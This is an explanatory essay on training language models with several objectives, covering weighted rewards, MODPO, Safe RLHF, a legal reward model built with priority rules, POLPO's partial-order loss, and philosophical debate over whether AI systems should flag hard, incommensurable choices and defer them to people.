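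The same thing happened in harder problems, which asked for an assignment of people to items, or to each other, that met a strict standard of stability. Some of these problems have no solution. The models answered too often that no such assignment existed when they had to construct one, but hardly ever chose "none of the above" when they had to pick from a list. Worked examples and explicit instructions not to make assumptions didn't reliably fix the models' errors. Letting them write code didn't help on the bundle questions, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

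None of the four models was the newest available when the study appeared, and newer ones may do better. The study also tests whether an answer follows from stated preferences, which is a question about missing information. A model could pass every test and still be unable to identify when two replies are incommensurable. Hosseini and colleagues cite a more direct result from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), which found that models don't reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices.

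A developer who adds an "incomparable" option to a model judge therefore can't assume that the judge will use it sensibly. The developer needs to test the judge both on pairs that people agree they can't rank and on pairs with an obvious winner, because a format change that fixes errors on one set may cause new errors on the other.

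## Weights, priority rules and partial orders

A developer can ask annotators to compare two responses in one respect at a time, instead of asking which is better overall. These narrower questions are much easier to answer for pairs like the complete reply A and the gentle reply B. The developer then has to turn the separate judgements into a training signal, and the result depends on the method used.

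We can show the difference using the illustrative scores for the two replies to the frightened patient. To do so, we add a third reply, a compromise that gives most of the facts in a fairly kind tone.

| Reply | Completeness | Gentleness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 5 |

### Weights

The simplest method gives each respect a weight and adds up the results:

overall reward = w₁ × r₁(x, y) + w₂ × r₂(x, y) + …

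Weighting the criteria produces a single score, so it ranks every pair. A beats B when completeness has more than half the weight and loses when completeness has less than half. The annotators' judgements are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights decides which reply the patient gets.

With weight w on completeness, the compromise scores 5 + w, which beats A only when w is below 0.4 and beats B only when w is above 0.6. It never comes first, so a model that maximised the weighted sum would never send it, although neither A nor B dominates it.

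Weights are also harder to interpret than they look. If the separate scores come from Bradley-Terry reward models, a gap between two scores measures how consistently annotators picked the same response. Suppose one reply contains a single extra fact, and 99% of annotators notice it and pick that reply as more complete. The gap in completeness is then 4.6 points, however little the fact matters to the patient. Equal weights on the completeness and gentleness scores therefore don't mean that the developer cares equally about both.

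*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends DPO to weighted objectives with a method called MODPO. We can derive it in the same way as DPO. If the policy is the best one for a weighted sum of completeness r₁ and gentleness r₂, then

w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂ = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Solving for r₁ and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(y₁ more complete than y₂) = σ( (1/w) × [β × (difference in log-ratios) − (1 − w) × (difference in r₂)] )

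The prompt's constant cancels as before. The developer needs a reward model for gentleness and a set of comparisons for completeness, but no reinforcement learning. When w is 1, the formula is the same as DPO's. Suppose w is 0.5, and the first response is 2 points less gentle than the second, but 73% of annotators find it more complete, which corresponds to a 1-point gain. The formula fits these judgements if the first response's scaled log-ratio is 0.5 lower than the second's, because 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

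Training with different weights produces a family of models that balance the objectives differently. In theory, they match the models that multi-objective RLHF would produce, with less computation. The experiments covered at most three objectives and didn't include multi-turn conversations. Comparing the models shows the trade-off between objectives, and a developer could let users choose between them, but someone still has to decide which balance to use.

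### Constraints

With a constraint, one can require a minimum score in one respect and then choose the reply that scores highest in another. If every reply must score at least 4 for gentleness, A is ruled out and the compromise is the most complete reply left, so it is chosen even though no weighting would select it.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to helpfulness and harmlessness. Their crowdworkers first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, one response to "How to become a serial killer" refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers in full. Annotators prefer the full answer for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness, without having to decide which quality matters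 more.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness comparisons train a "cost model", C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Its loss has an extra term for each response, −log σ(C) if the response is unsafe and −log σ(−C) if it is safe, which pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. The safety labels are needed to set this zero point, because same-prompt comparisons alone would leave an unknown constant in the costs for each prompt, and it would make no sense to compare those costs with one limit.

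Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they used an average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. An average is a much weaker requirement, because safe responses can make up for harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint when d is zero. In the patient's case, a policy that sent A 80% of the time and B 20% would have an average gentleness of exactly 4. Its average completeness would be 8, higher than the compromise's 6, so the averaged constraint favours sending most patients the blunt reply.

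*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the constraint on average cost. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

To enforce the constraint, Dai and colleagues maximised R − λC and adjusted the multiplier λ during training. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Each training step therefore uses a weighted sum, but the developer sets the cost limit rather than the weight, which is adjusted automatically.

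The researchers compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier. This is a little surprising, because with the usual KL penalty and perfect optimisation, some fixed weight would lead to the same policy as the constraint. The multiplier's advantage may come from how training reaches that policy, or the right weight may lie between the ones they tried.

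The separate labels also made annotation more reliable. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on a single overall preference. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. Training on overall preferences between the same first-round responses made the model considerably more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. These comparisons are the best evidence for separating the labels.

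After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses to the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the model as more helpful. The researchers added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers before the second and third rounds, so the result doesn't depend on the labels alone.

Later evidence also supports separate labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), also from Peking University, reports that models trained on separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better on both than those trained on a single label. An earlier dataset paper, *BeaverTails* (2023), found no significant correlation between a response's helpfulness score and its safety label, so the two seem to measure different things. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) says that ordinary RLHF may overemphasise helpfulness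 at the expense of safety, which is the practical reason for separating them.

Safe RLHF separates only safety from the other values. Replies A and B would probably both count as safe, so the choice between them would depend on the helpfulness label, which still mixes completeness and gentleness. A developer could add a gentleness constraint, but would then have to decide how gentle a reply must be.

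### Priority rules

A priority rule ranks the criteria by importance. It compares two responses on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. If completeness comes first, A beats B. A would also beat a response with a completeness of 8.9 and a gentleness of 10.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used such a rule to build preference data for legal questions. They wanted a reward model that favours answers based on the documents provided, or declining to answer when the documents aren't sufficient. For each of 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, they assembled six sets of passages, only three of which contained the passage with the answer. Four language models answered every question from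 every set, which produced 2,400 responses.

Another language model labelled each response on up to four dimensions. When the passages contained the answer, the rule compared two responses in this order:

1. Answer behaviour: an attempt to answer beats declining to answer.
2. Faithfulness: an answer that the passages fully support beats one that they support less well.
3. Correctness: a correct answer beats an incorrect one.
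4. Completeness: an answer with the necessary conditions and exceptions beats one without them.

When the passages didn't contain the answer, the rule used only answer behaviour, and declining beat attempting. One question that the passages do answer is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The passage says that the court may excuse a juror who can't be impartial, so a response saying that the court may do so but doesn't have to is preferred to one that calls the passages insufficient.

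Each of the 600 cases had a question, a set of passages and four responses, which gives six pairs per case and 3,600 comparisons in total. The researchers discarded the 2,380 pairs in which the two responses tied on everything the rule considered, leaving 1,220 preference pairs.

| Deciding dimension | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answer behaviour, passages sufficient | 610 | 50% |
| Answer behaviour, passages insufficient | 347 | 28% |
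| Faithfulness | 169 | 14% |
| Correctness | 56 | 5% |
| Completeness | 38 | 3% |

Whether a response attempted an answer settled 957 of the 1,220 pairs, and correctness settled only 56. Oddly, the order of the list means that a response wrongly saying the judge must excuse the juror would rank above one that declined to answer. This matters in law, where, as Franzone and colleagues themselves point out, refusing is often better than giving a confident answer without support. When the passages were sufficient, roughly a fifth of the attempted answers fell short in faithfulness, correctness or completeness, and the rule ranks each of these above any refusal.

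Small differences near the top of the list can also outweigh large ones further down. One unsupported secondary claim makes an answer "partially supported", so a correct and complete answer with that flaw loses to a fully supported answer that reaches the wrong conclusion. Because the labels have only a few levels, a weighted sum with steep enough weights could reproduce the priority rule exactly. If we score faithfulness from 0 to 3 and each of the other dimensions 0 or 1, weights of 16 for an attempt, 4 for faithfulness, 2 for correctness and 1 for completeness give the same order.

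A priority rule also depends heavily on the reliability of its top dimensions. Three more models labelled the responses, but no lawyers checked the labels. The four judges agreed almost perfectly about answer behaviour, but they agreed less about faithfulness (kappa 0.38) than about correctness (0.77) or completeness (0.72). The rule therefore ranks faithfulness, the least reliable semantic label, above the two more reliable ones. This had little effect overall, since the other judges' labels preserved 91.7% of the preferences and reversed only 1.2%, but most of those preferences depended on answer behaviour.

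The lopsided data also made length a problem. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the attempted answers paired with them about 100, so a reward model's accuracy could depend on how it treated length. Training Ministral-8B on the original legal pairs raised its accuracy on unseen pairs only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to even out the lengths, training raised it to 81.8%. But 242 of the 280 pairs in that test were decided by answer behaviour and just 14 by correctness or completeness, so the result mainly shows that the model learned when to answer. The study didn't test whether better reward models lead to better legal answers. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could strike a different balance.

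### Partial orders

Weights and priority rules determine which response wins when each is better in some respect. A developer can instead train only on pairs where one response dominates the other, and leave the remaining pairs unordered. Yamashita and colleagues do this with partial-order likelihood policy optimization (POLPO).

They apply it to tasks where programs called verifiers check several requirements, such as whether code passes each of its tests. Suppose a model writes three programs, and 1 means that a program passed a test.

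| Program | Test results | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.33 |

An all-pass reward gives 1 only to a program that passes every test, so it treats these three programs as equally bad. A pass-rate reward ranks program 1 above program 2, although program 2 passes a test that program 1 fails. Program 1 Pareto-dominates program 3 because it passes every test that program 3 passes and one more. Pareto dominance does not rank program 2 against either of them. As in the small improvement test, treating the unranked pairs as ties would erase the one clear improvement, that of program 1 over program 3.

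The next step is to turn this partial order into a loss. Each program has a score, which is DPO's scaled log-ratio. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to whole rankings, converts the scores into probabilities. It picks the top program with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way. Write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three exponentials and E for their sum. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3:

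P(1, 2, 3) = e₁/E × e₂/(e₂ + e₃)

P(1, 3, 2) = e₁/E × e₃/(e₂ + e₃)

P(2, 1, 3) = e₂/E × e₁/(e₁ + e₃)

The first two add up to e₁/E. Adding the third gives

e₁/E × (1 + e₂/(e₁ + e₃)) = e₁/E × E/(e₁ + e₃) = e₁/(e₁ + e₃)

Program 2's score cancels out. If the exponentials are 1, 2 and 1, the three probabilities are 1/6, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2. The sum would still be 1/2 if program 2's exponential were 200.

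POLPO's loss is the negative logarithm of this total. Here it equals the DPO loss for programs 1 and 3, so training raises the score of program 1 relative to program 3 without directly affecting program 2. Program 2's probability may still change, because the same network produces all three programs. An unordered pair gives POLPO no training signal, unlike the four-label model from the previous section, which treats such a pair as an outcome to predict.

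With more than one comparison, the loss generally differs from a sum of DPO losses. If program 1 dominates two others that are level with each other, and all the scores are equal, the probability that it comes first is 1/3. Adding two DPO losses would amount to multiplying two probabilities of 1/2, which gives 1/4, as though the comparisons were independent. An efficient algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the compatible rankings without listing them. In the coding experiments, it took less than 0.1% of the training time for groups of eight or sixteen programs.

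### Tests on programs and instructions

The researchers first used a small puzzle based on FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise. Given a number, the program must return "Fizz" if it is divisible by 3, "Buzz" if it is divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" if it is divisible by both, and otherwise the number itself. The model chose a divisor and a word for each of three branches, and the program used the first branch that applied. Each number from 1 to 60 served as a test. In the hardest version, only 2 of about 5.5 million possible choices were fully correct.

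They compared POLPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours responses with rewards above their group's average. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs, in all five runs for each of three pairs of divisors. With the all-pass reward, GRPO never reached 90% within 512,000 samples. With the pass-rate reward, it reached 90% in three of the five runs for two of the pairs and in one of the five for the other.

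A pass rate can mislead when the divisors are 3 and 11. A program that checks for 3 first and 11 second gets every number right except 33, so it passes 59 of the 60 tests. A correct program has to check for 33 first. A program that does this but has no branch for 3 gets 33 right and 19 other numbers wrong. The pass-rate reward ranks this second program far below the first, while dominance leaves the two unordered. After 153,600 programs, the pass-rate model passed 98.1% of tests on average, but its chance of getting 33 right was 0.03%, compared with a 99.3% chance for POLPO.

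The gains were smaller with real language models. Yamashita and colleagues trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and tested them on 500 new problems from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They measured how many problems each model solved completely, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00% | 62.40% |
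| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.47% | 66.53% |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.47% | 66.60% |
| GRPO, using dominance | 40.53% | 66.20% |
| DPO on every dominance pair | 39.73% | 66.27% |
| POLPO's loss, comparing only full passes with the rest | 39.93% | 66.40% |
| POLPO's loss, ordered by pass rate | 42.00% | 67.40% |
| POLPO | 44.73% | 67.93% |

The smaller model solves about 11 more problems out of 500 when trained with POLPO than with the pass-rate reward, and the larger model solves about 7 more. The variants that change either the comparisons or the loss do worse, so the researchers conclude that the method needs both dominance and the new loss.

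That conclusion is less secure than it appears from the table. On MBPP, at most about 7% of the smaller model's groups, and 2% of the larger model's, contained both a dominance pair and a pair in real conflict. In nearly all the others, ordering by dominance and ordering by pass rate give the same comparisons. The 2.7-point gap between those two versions of POLPO at the smaller size must therefore come from a small share of the data or partly from chance. At the larger size, the gap is well within the variation between runs. The versions with all-pass comparisons and with GRPO's update are also harder to compare with POLPO because they used GRPO's learning rate, which was 2.5 times lower than POLPO's for the smaller model and 5 times lower for the larger one.

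Conflicts were more common on APPS, a set of harder problems with varying numbers of tests, where they appeared in roughly 14% to 23% of groups. POLPO solved 25.9% of the new APPS problems, compared with 23.3% for the pass-rate reward and 24.3% for the best alternative. However, the researchers trained each method only once.

They also tested whether models could follow several instructions at once. IFM5 has prompts with up to five constraints on content or format, and MulDimIF's prompts vary more in difficulty. MathIF also requires the right answer to a mathematics problem. The table shows the share of responses that met every requirement.

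| Training | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-pass reward | 56.4% | 88.3% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 57.1% | 89.1% | 30.7% |
| DPO on every dominance pair | 61.0% | 89.0% | 31.9% |
| POLPO | 61.3% | 90.1% | 33.8% |

On IFM5, plain DPO trained on the same dominance pairs got nearly all of the benefit, so the choice of comparisons probably mattered more there than POLPO's way of combining them.

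### How often one response dominates another

Dominance becomes rarer as the number of requirements grows. Suppose two responses each pass K independent checks half the time. On any one check, the first response does at least as well as the second with probability 3/4, since the only exception is that it fails and the other passes. It does at least as well on every check with probability (3/4)^K. This includes the cases where the results are identical, which have probability (1/2)^K, so we subtract those. Either response could be the better one, so the probability that one dominates the other is

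2 × [(3/4)^K − (1/2)^K]

| Checks | One dominates | Identical results | Each passes a check the other fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 59% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% | 56% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 99% |

Sampling more responses raises the chance of finding a dominance pair. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, and with ten checks we would expect about three of them to be dominance pairs. With twenty checks, most groups of eight would have none. POLPO gets no training signal from a group without a dominance pair, which Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

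Their own data are much more favourable than this calculation. Only about 1% of groups had different results but no dominance pair. Real checks aren't independent, because a program that crashes fails every test and a good one passes most of them. Conflicts also became rarer as the models improved. On MulDimIF, the share of groups with both a dominance pair and a conflict fell from 31% to 0.5% during training, largely because more groups had identical results.

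Dominance is likely to be rarer when annotators judge the quality of an answer than when it is scored by pass-or-fail checks, because those checks produce many ties, and ties make dominance easier. If annotators gave finely graded scores on K independent qualities, one of two responses would dominate the other with probability 2 × (1/2)^K, which is 25% for three qualities and 0.2% for ten. Dominance would be rarer still if the qualities tend to conflict, as completeness and gentleness may when the answer contains bad news. As Wang argues, some of the pairs left unordered have an obvious winner. For example, a program that passes the first 99 of 100 tests is clearly better than one that passes only the last, but doesn't dominate it.

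All the evidence for POLPO comes from requirements that can be checked automatically and that the developer wants a single response to meet together. An unordered pair is then a temporary difficulty, because a program that passes every test dominates any program that fails one. Some conflicts between replies to the patient are similar, since a reply that gave all the facts gently would dominate both A and B. But if the patient dreads the survival figures themselves, there may be no reply that is best in both respects. Dominance would then help the model avoid needlessly poor replies, but it wouldn't determine which of the remaining ones to send.

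The trained model will still favour some replies over others, even when the training comparisons leave them unranked. POLPO's comparisons never ranked a correct answer that broke an instruction against an incorrect one that followed it. With reasoning switched off on MathIF, the model trained with POLPO followed all its formatting and content instructions 81.4% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the all-pass reward, but got the mathematics right only 26.9% of the time, compared with 31.4%. The pass-rate reward led to a similar balance, at 76.0% and 27.1%.

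## Whether an AI system should recognise hard choices and leave them to people

A model trained only on dominance pairs still has to send the frightened patient some reply, but it could first ask whether they want the survival figures tonight. Ruth Chang thinks an AI system should stop and ask like this whenever its options are on a par, and that current systems can't because of how designers build them. Kangyu Wang agrees that current systems can't recognise such choices, but doubts that AI systems should always leave them to people.

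### Chang's two mistakes

Chang believes that AI design rests on two false assumptions about value. The first is that a designer can replace a value with a measurable stand-in, or proxy. According to *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she argued that such proxies fail to track values across a wide range of circumstances. In preference training, for example, developers who want helpful responses reward whatever annotators tend to choose. Chang would prefer "value-based" systems that mostly process evaluative facts, such as the fact that a job candidate is patient with trainees. These systems may still depend on proxies, because a machine can learn that a candidate is patient only from what somebody has said or done, and the designer has to decide which evidence to trust.

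The second assumption is that one option is always better than another, worse or equally good. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* gives an argument that we can set out as follows:

1. People often face options that are on a par.
2. Current systems can represent only better, worse and equal.
3. When options are on a par, such a system therefore gives a verdict that misdescribes them.
4. Machines that make choices for people, and are aligned with their values, should face hard choices too.
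5. So designers should build machines that recognise when options are on a par, and bring people in at that point.

Premise 2 is true of ordinary reward models and of DPO. Stephen Downes objects on his blog that deep learning systems weigh many complex possibilities, as humans do, but a network can do this and still end with a single score. He also asks what "human values" are, which is a better question because premise 4 assumes there is something definite to align with.

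The last step depends specifically on parity. Chang objected that the vagueness view would permit a coin toss. She thinks uncertainty and incomparability would permit one too, so in her view only parity makes a coin toss inappropriate on the merits. Someone who thinks the complete reply and the gentle reply are incomparable could therefore agree that the machine misdescribes them and still let it choose at random. There may be other reasons to involve a person. The patient arguably has a right to decide how much to hear, which doesn't depend on any theory of value.

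In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, Chang answers the objection that a system with this flaw would go wrong only in hard cases. She compares the system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, home and spouse. Each choice may be good, but the child ends up living the life the parents had in mind. The comparison is convincing for decisions that shape a life, but less so for a chatbot choosing between two sensible layouts for a list.

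Chang also says that if designers had left out equality, they would obviously correct the mistake, so they should do the same for parity. In practice, they have often left equality out, for instance by using rating scales without a midpoint.

### The Parity Framework in a hiring committee

Chang's alternative is the Parity Framework, or Parity Model, which she is developing with a team that includes the roboticist Nick Hawes and the logician Kit Fine. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how their system would handle recruitment. Programmers give the system criteria for the job, and it compares the candidates. If the choice between two is hard, it flags the pair to the hiring committee instead of forcing a decision. The committee discusses which values matter most, and its answer affects both the appointment and how the algorithm works afterwards.

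Suppose a hospital needs a ward manager. Maria is outstanding in emergencies and an adequate teacher, while Tom is an outstanding teacher and adequate in emergencies. The system reports that they are on a par. After discussion, the committee decides that the ward should stand for good teaching. The system then gives teaching slightly more weight, and Tom ranks first. When a similar pair applies next year, the system may rank them without asking the committee.

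On Chang's view, the committee created a new reason to appoint Tom by committing to teaching, and did not just reveal a preference it already had. She calls this a will-based reason, and thinks machines can't create one for people, however sophisticated they become. People can also drift into an option because it is the easiest to take, so the system would need to know whether the committee had committed or drifted. If the committee had picked Tom just to end the meeting, giving teaching more weight would record a commitment that nobody had made. The system couldn't tell this from the appointment alone, just as it couldn't infer a settled preference from the traveller's booking for Lisbon.

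The team is also designing a language-model app for personal decisions. A user describes a choice, and the app judges whether it is hard, goes through the values involved and asks what the user might commit to. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, supports a limited role of this kind for AI. He argues that AI can help a person create will-based reasons, but if the values of the options don't already determine a rational choice, its help doesn't change that.

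Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the work as a one-year project with simplified "toy" models and gives no results, so it is too early to say whether the system can recognise parity reliably.

Chang developed her proposal partly in response to Bryce Goodman, who had drawn a stricter conclusion from her theory. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Goodman argues that machine learning always needs an objective function, which compresses a problem into one number, and that human values can't always be compressed this way. He concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve some choices, such as the choice between rival definitions of fairness, which he thinks can be on a par. People have to commit to a definition before an AI system can apply it.

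Goodman also identifies a difficulty for systems meant to flag hard choices. A choice is hard because of how its options compare, whatever its subject or importance. Deciding whether to marry the person you love may be easy even though it is a big choice, while a small choice between holidays in Italy and Ethiopia may be hard. A designer therefore can't just list sensitive topics and have the system stop when one comes up.

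### Wang's identification problem

Wang complains that Chang and Goodman don't explain which technologies they mean or why it matters if a machine can't recognise hard choices. His own argument starts from how an AI agent with several objectives chooses:

1. It either combines the objectives into one score or finds the options that no other option dominates.
2. A single score makes every pair comparable, so it leaves no room for incommensurability.
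3. The undominated options may be incommensurable, but some may be equally good and others may be obviously better than the rest.
4. So neither method identifies incommensurable options.

Wang calls this the identification problem. In a self-driving car, for example, a planner using the first method scores possible trajectories on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the one with the best weighted total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, but nobody claims that the result is a defensible way to distribute risk on the road.

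Wang describes a liver transplant study by Bertsimas and colleagues that illustrates the second. They simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers. One ranked patients across the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each policy. They could then eliminate the dominated policies, but they left the choice among the others to policymakers.

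Wang thinks the identification problem causes three kinds of harm, the first of which he calls "blockage". Suppose every expert in ethics agreed that fairness and efficiency both matter, and that no exact exchange rate between them is correct. An agent that used one exact rate would misrepresent their view, even though the experts had no disagreement or uncertainty left to resolve. Only a few moral theories, such as pure utilitarianism, avoid this problem.

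However, the agent wouldn't necessarily act badly. If its exchange rate is one of the permissible ones, a reasonable person could prefer any option it picks. Its errors are treating that option as better and never asking anyone. Chang's comparison with parents is also about these errors.

The second harm is a loss of trust. If Sartre's student had chosen between his mother and the Free French without difficulty, we would suspect that something was wrong with him, and Wang expects people to feel the same about a machine that treats no choice as hard. Wang accepts that people have long trusted ordinary software that does the same, but replies that AI systems are more general and less closely supervised. A system could also win back trust just by sounding torn, so people's trust is a poor guide to whether it has recognised a hard choice.

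The third harm, unreliable preference data, is the best supported of the three, because studies of annotators have found many inconsistent answers.

### Two reward functions that have to agree

Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward functions that are largely alike but weight the objectives slightly differently. Each set of weights represents a permissible way to make the trade-off. If all the functions score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If each function scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If different functions score different options highest, the choice is hard.

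Suppose an agent booking a holiday scores Lisbon 8 for value for money and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona 4 and 9. Function 1 gives value for money 55% of the weight, and function 2 gives it 45%. A cheaper hotel raises Lisbon's value score to 8.4, and a much cheaper one to 9.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Verdict against Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 6.25 | 6.75 | |
| Lisbon | 6.65 | 6.35 | Hard choice |
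| Lisbon, cheaper hotel | 6.87 | 6.53 | Hard choice |
| Lisbon, much cheaper hotel | 7.20 | 6.80 | Lisbon preferred |

Both functions prefer Lisbon with the cheaper hotel to Lisbon without it, but they still disagree about whether Lisbon or Barcelona is better. Because this small improvement doesn't settle the choice, the agent isn't treating the cities as equal, though the larger improvement does settle it. The ensemble also handles the easy cases that dominance leaves open, because no permissible weighting would favour a piece of cake over preventing the Holocaust.

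Two functions are enough here because Lisbon's lead is 8w − 4, where w is the weight on value for money, and so rises steadily with w. If the highest and lowest permissible weights favour the same city, so does every weight between them. With more objectives, the agent would need a function for each corner of the permissible range. Wang expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive, though most of the expense would come from training separate reward models, since reweighting scores the agent already has takes almost no computation.

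As with permissible orderings in general, the harder problem is deciding which weights to allow. If we narrow the range to between 48% and 52%, the cheaper hotel is enough to make both functions rank Lisbon higher. So whoever sets the range is making a value judgement about which choices the agent flags. A range is still easier to defend than a single weight, which implies a precision that nobody has.

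Functions might also disagree only because developers learned them from preference data too sparse to determine the weights. Wang distinguishes his ensemble from robust optimisation, which treats the weights as uncertain and assumes that one set is correct. But the disagreement would look the same in the output either way, so designers need independent grounds for thinking that several sets of weights are permissible. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration and doesn't test it.

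### Finding a choice hard and still having to choose

When the two functions rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, the agent still has to book something or ask. Wang calls this the resolution problem. He defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. People do this by reconsidering what they want. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a similar way. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules that humans designed for human purposes.

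The agent can easily pick arbitrarily. It could choose at random, or drop function 2 and book Lisbon. If the traveller says that saving money matters more this year, the agent may also drop function 2 and book Lisbon. The calculation is the same, but it reflects a decision about what matters only when the traveller has made one.

Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate when choosing a holiday, but Chang would say that parity rules out a coin toss even here. On her view, a system should therefore stop for trivial hard choices as well as serious ones, unless an outside reason, such as saving time, lets it pick.

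Wang considers whether developers should build agents that can resolve hard choices for themselves, but doesn't reach a verdict. An agent that changes its objectives might adopt ones that people don't share, and its behaviour would be harder to interpret. There may also be trade-offs that only humans should make. In favour of such agents, he suggests that we could hold AI agents accountable for hard choices only if they resolve them, because random picks break the link between an agent's internal states and its actions. He concedes that most philosophers seem sceptical about such accountability. At present, the risks are much easier to see than the benefits.

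### Norms suited to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that preferences are an unreliable target. It proposes aligning an AI system with norms suited to its role. A health assistant's norms, for instance, might be to tell the truth, avoid needless distress and respect the patient's wishes.

Wang replies that such norms can conflict too. Truthfulness favours the complete reply to the patient, while avoiding distress favours the gentle one, so the system still faces the same hard choice. He also expects preference data to remain important because there is so much of it, and because the alternatives rely more on experts and are therefore less democratic.

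His first reply shows that norms can't remove every hard choice, but they could still make hard choices rarer. A tool that helps doctors plan treatment should clearly give all the facts, while a service for the newly bereaved should put gentleness first. In the ensemble, the system's role narrows the range of permissible weights. It also provides a reason for the narrower range, which annotators' choices don't.

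### Decisions that are too fast or too frequent

Handing a choice to a person takes time. Suppose a self-driving car chooses a trajectory ten times a second, and one choice in a thousand is hard. The driver would get a question every 100 seconds, usually too late to answer. Wang points out that this would defeat the purpose of the car and create serious safety hazards, and he thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. He would focus on agents whose decisions are neither very fast nor very frequent.

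The liver study suggests that people could avoid this problem by making the value judgement once, in advance, when there is time to argue about it. The system can then apply the resulting policy to each case without stopping. The policy will still rank some patients whom a thoughtful committee would find impossible to rank. Chang's framework lies between these approaches, because the committee decides individual hard cases and each decision changes how the system ranks later ones.

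Military use is a test of how far deferral to people can go. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes an early-stage project, led by Goodman and involving Chang, to build personalised algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior commanders face in war games and in the field. Commanders may have time to deliberate during war games and planning, but it is less clear that they would in combat.

Slower decisions also raise the question of who should choose. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) extend Chang's idea from one person to many stakeholders. They argue that hard choices are then inherently political, because stakeholders have different interests and unequal power. The patient is clearly the right person to ask about the survival figures, but it is much less clear who should choose a policy for livers. A system that just refers the matter to its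 operator gives the operator's values priority.

### Predicting that people will find a choice hard

A language model can already explain thoughtfully why Lisbon and Barcelona are hard to choose between, but Wang doesn't think this shows that it has found the choice hard. He thinks it plays the part of a decision-maker by predicting text and has no interest of its own in seafood or Gaudí. His argument about optimisers therefore may not apply directly to language models, since they aren't weighing the traveller's objectives.

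That objection matters a good deal if the aim is a machine that deliberates as people do, but less if the aim is only to decide when to ask a person. A model that accurately predicted which choices people find hard could hand them over at the right moments without understanding them. Wang accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts that it is feasible, because the training data seldom distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty.

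There appear to be no published results from tests of whether models can make that distinction. According to Wang, many studies of language models as decision-makers use tests from economics, which assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Others present ethical dilemmas, but a conflict between two principles doesn't show that the options are incommensurable. The closest results show models filling gaps in people's stated preferences and failing to reproduce human indecision.

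Allan McCay, who published an article on AI and incommensurability in 2025, suggests a "Turing Test of incommensurability". In his 2026 forum post, *an incommensurability benchmark*, he asks readers what a good benchmark would look like. The post contains no test items, scoring method or results.

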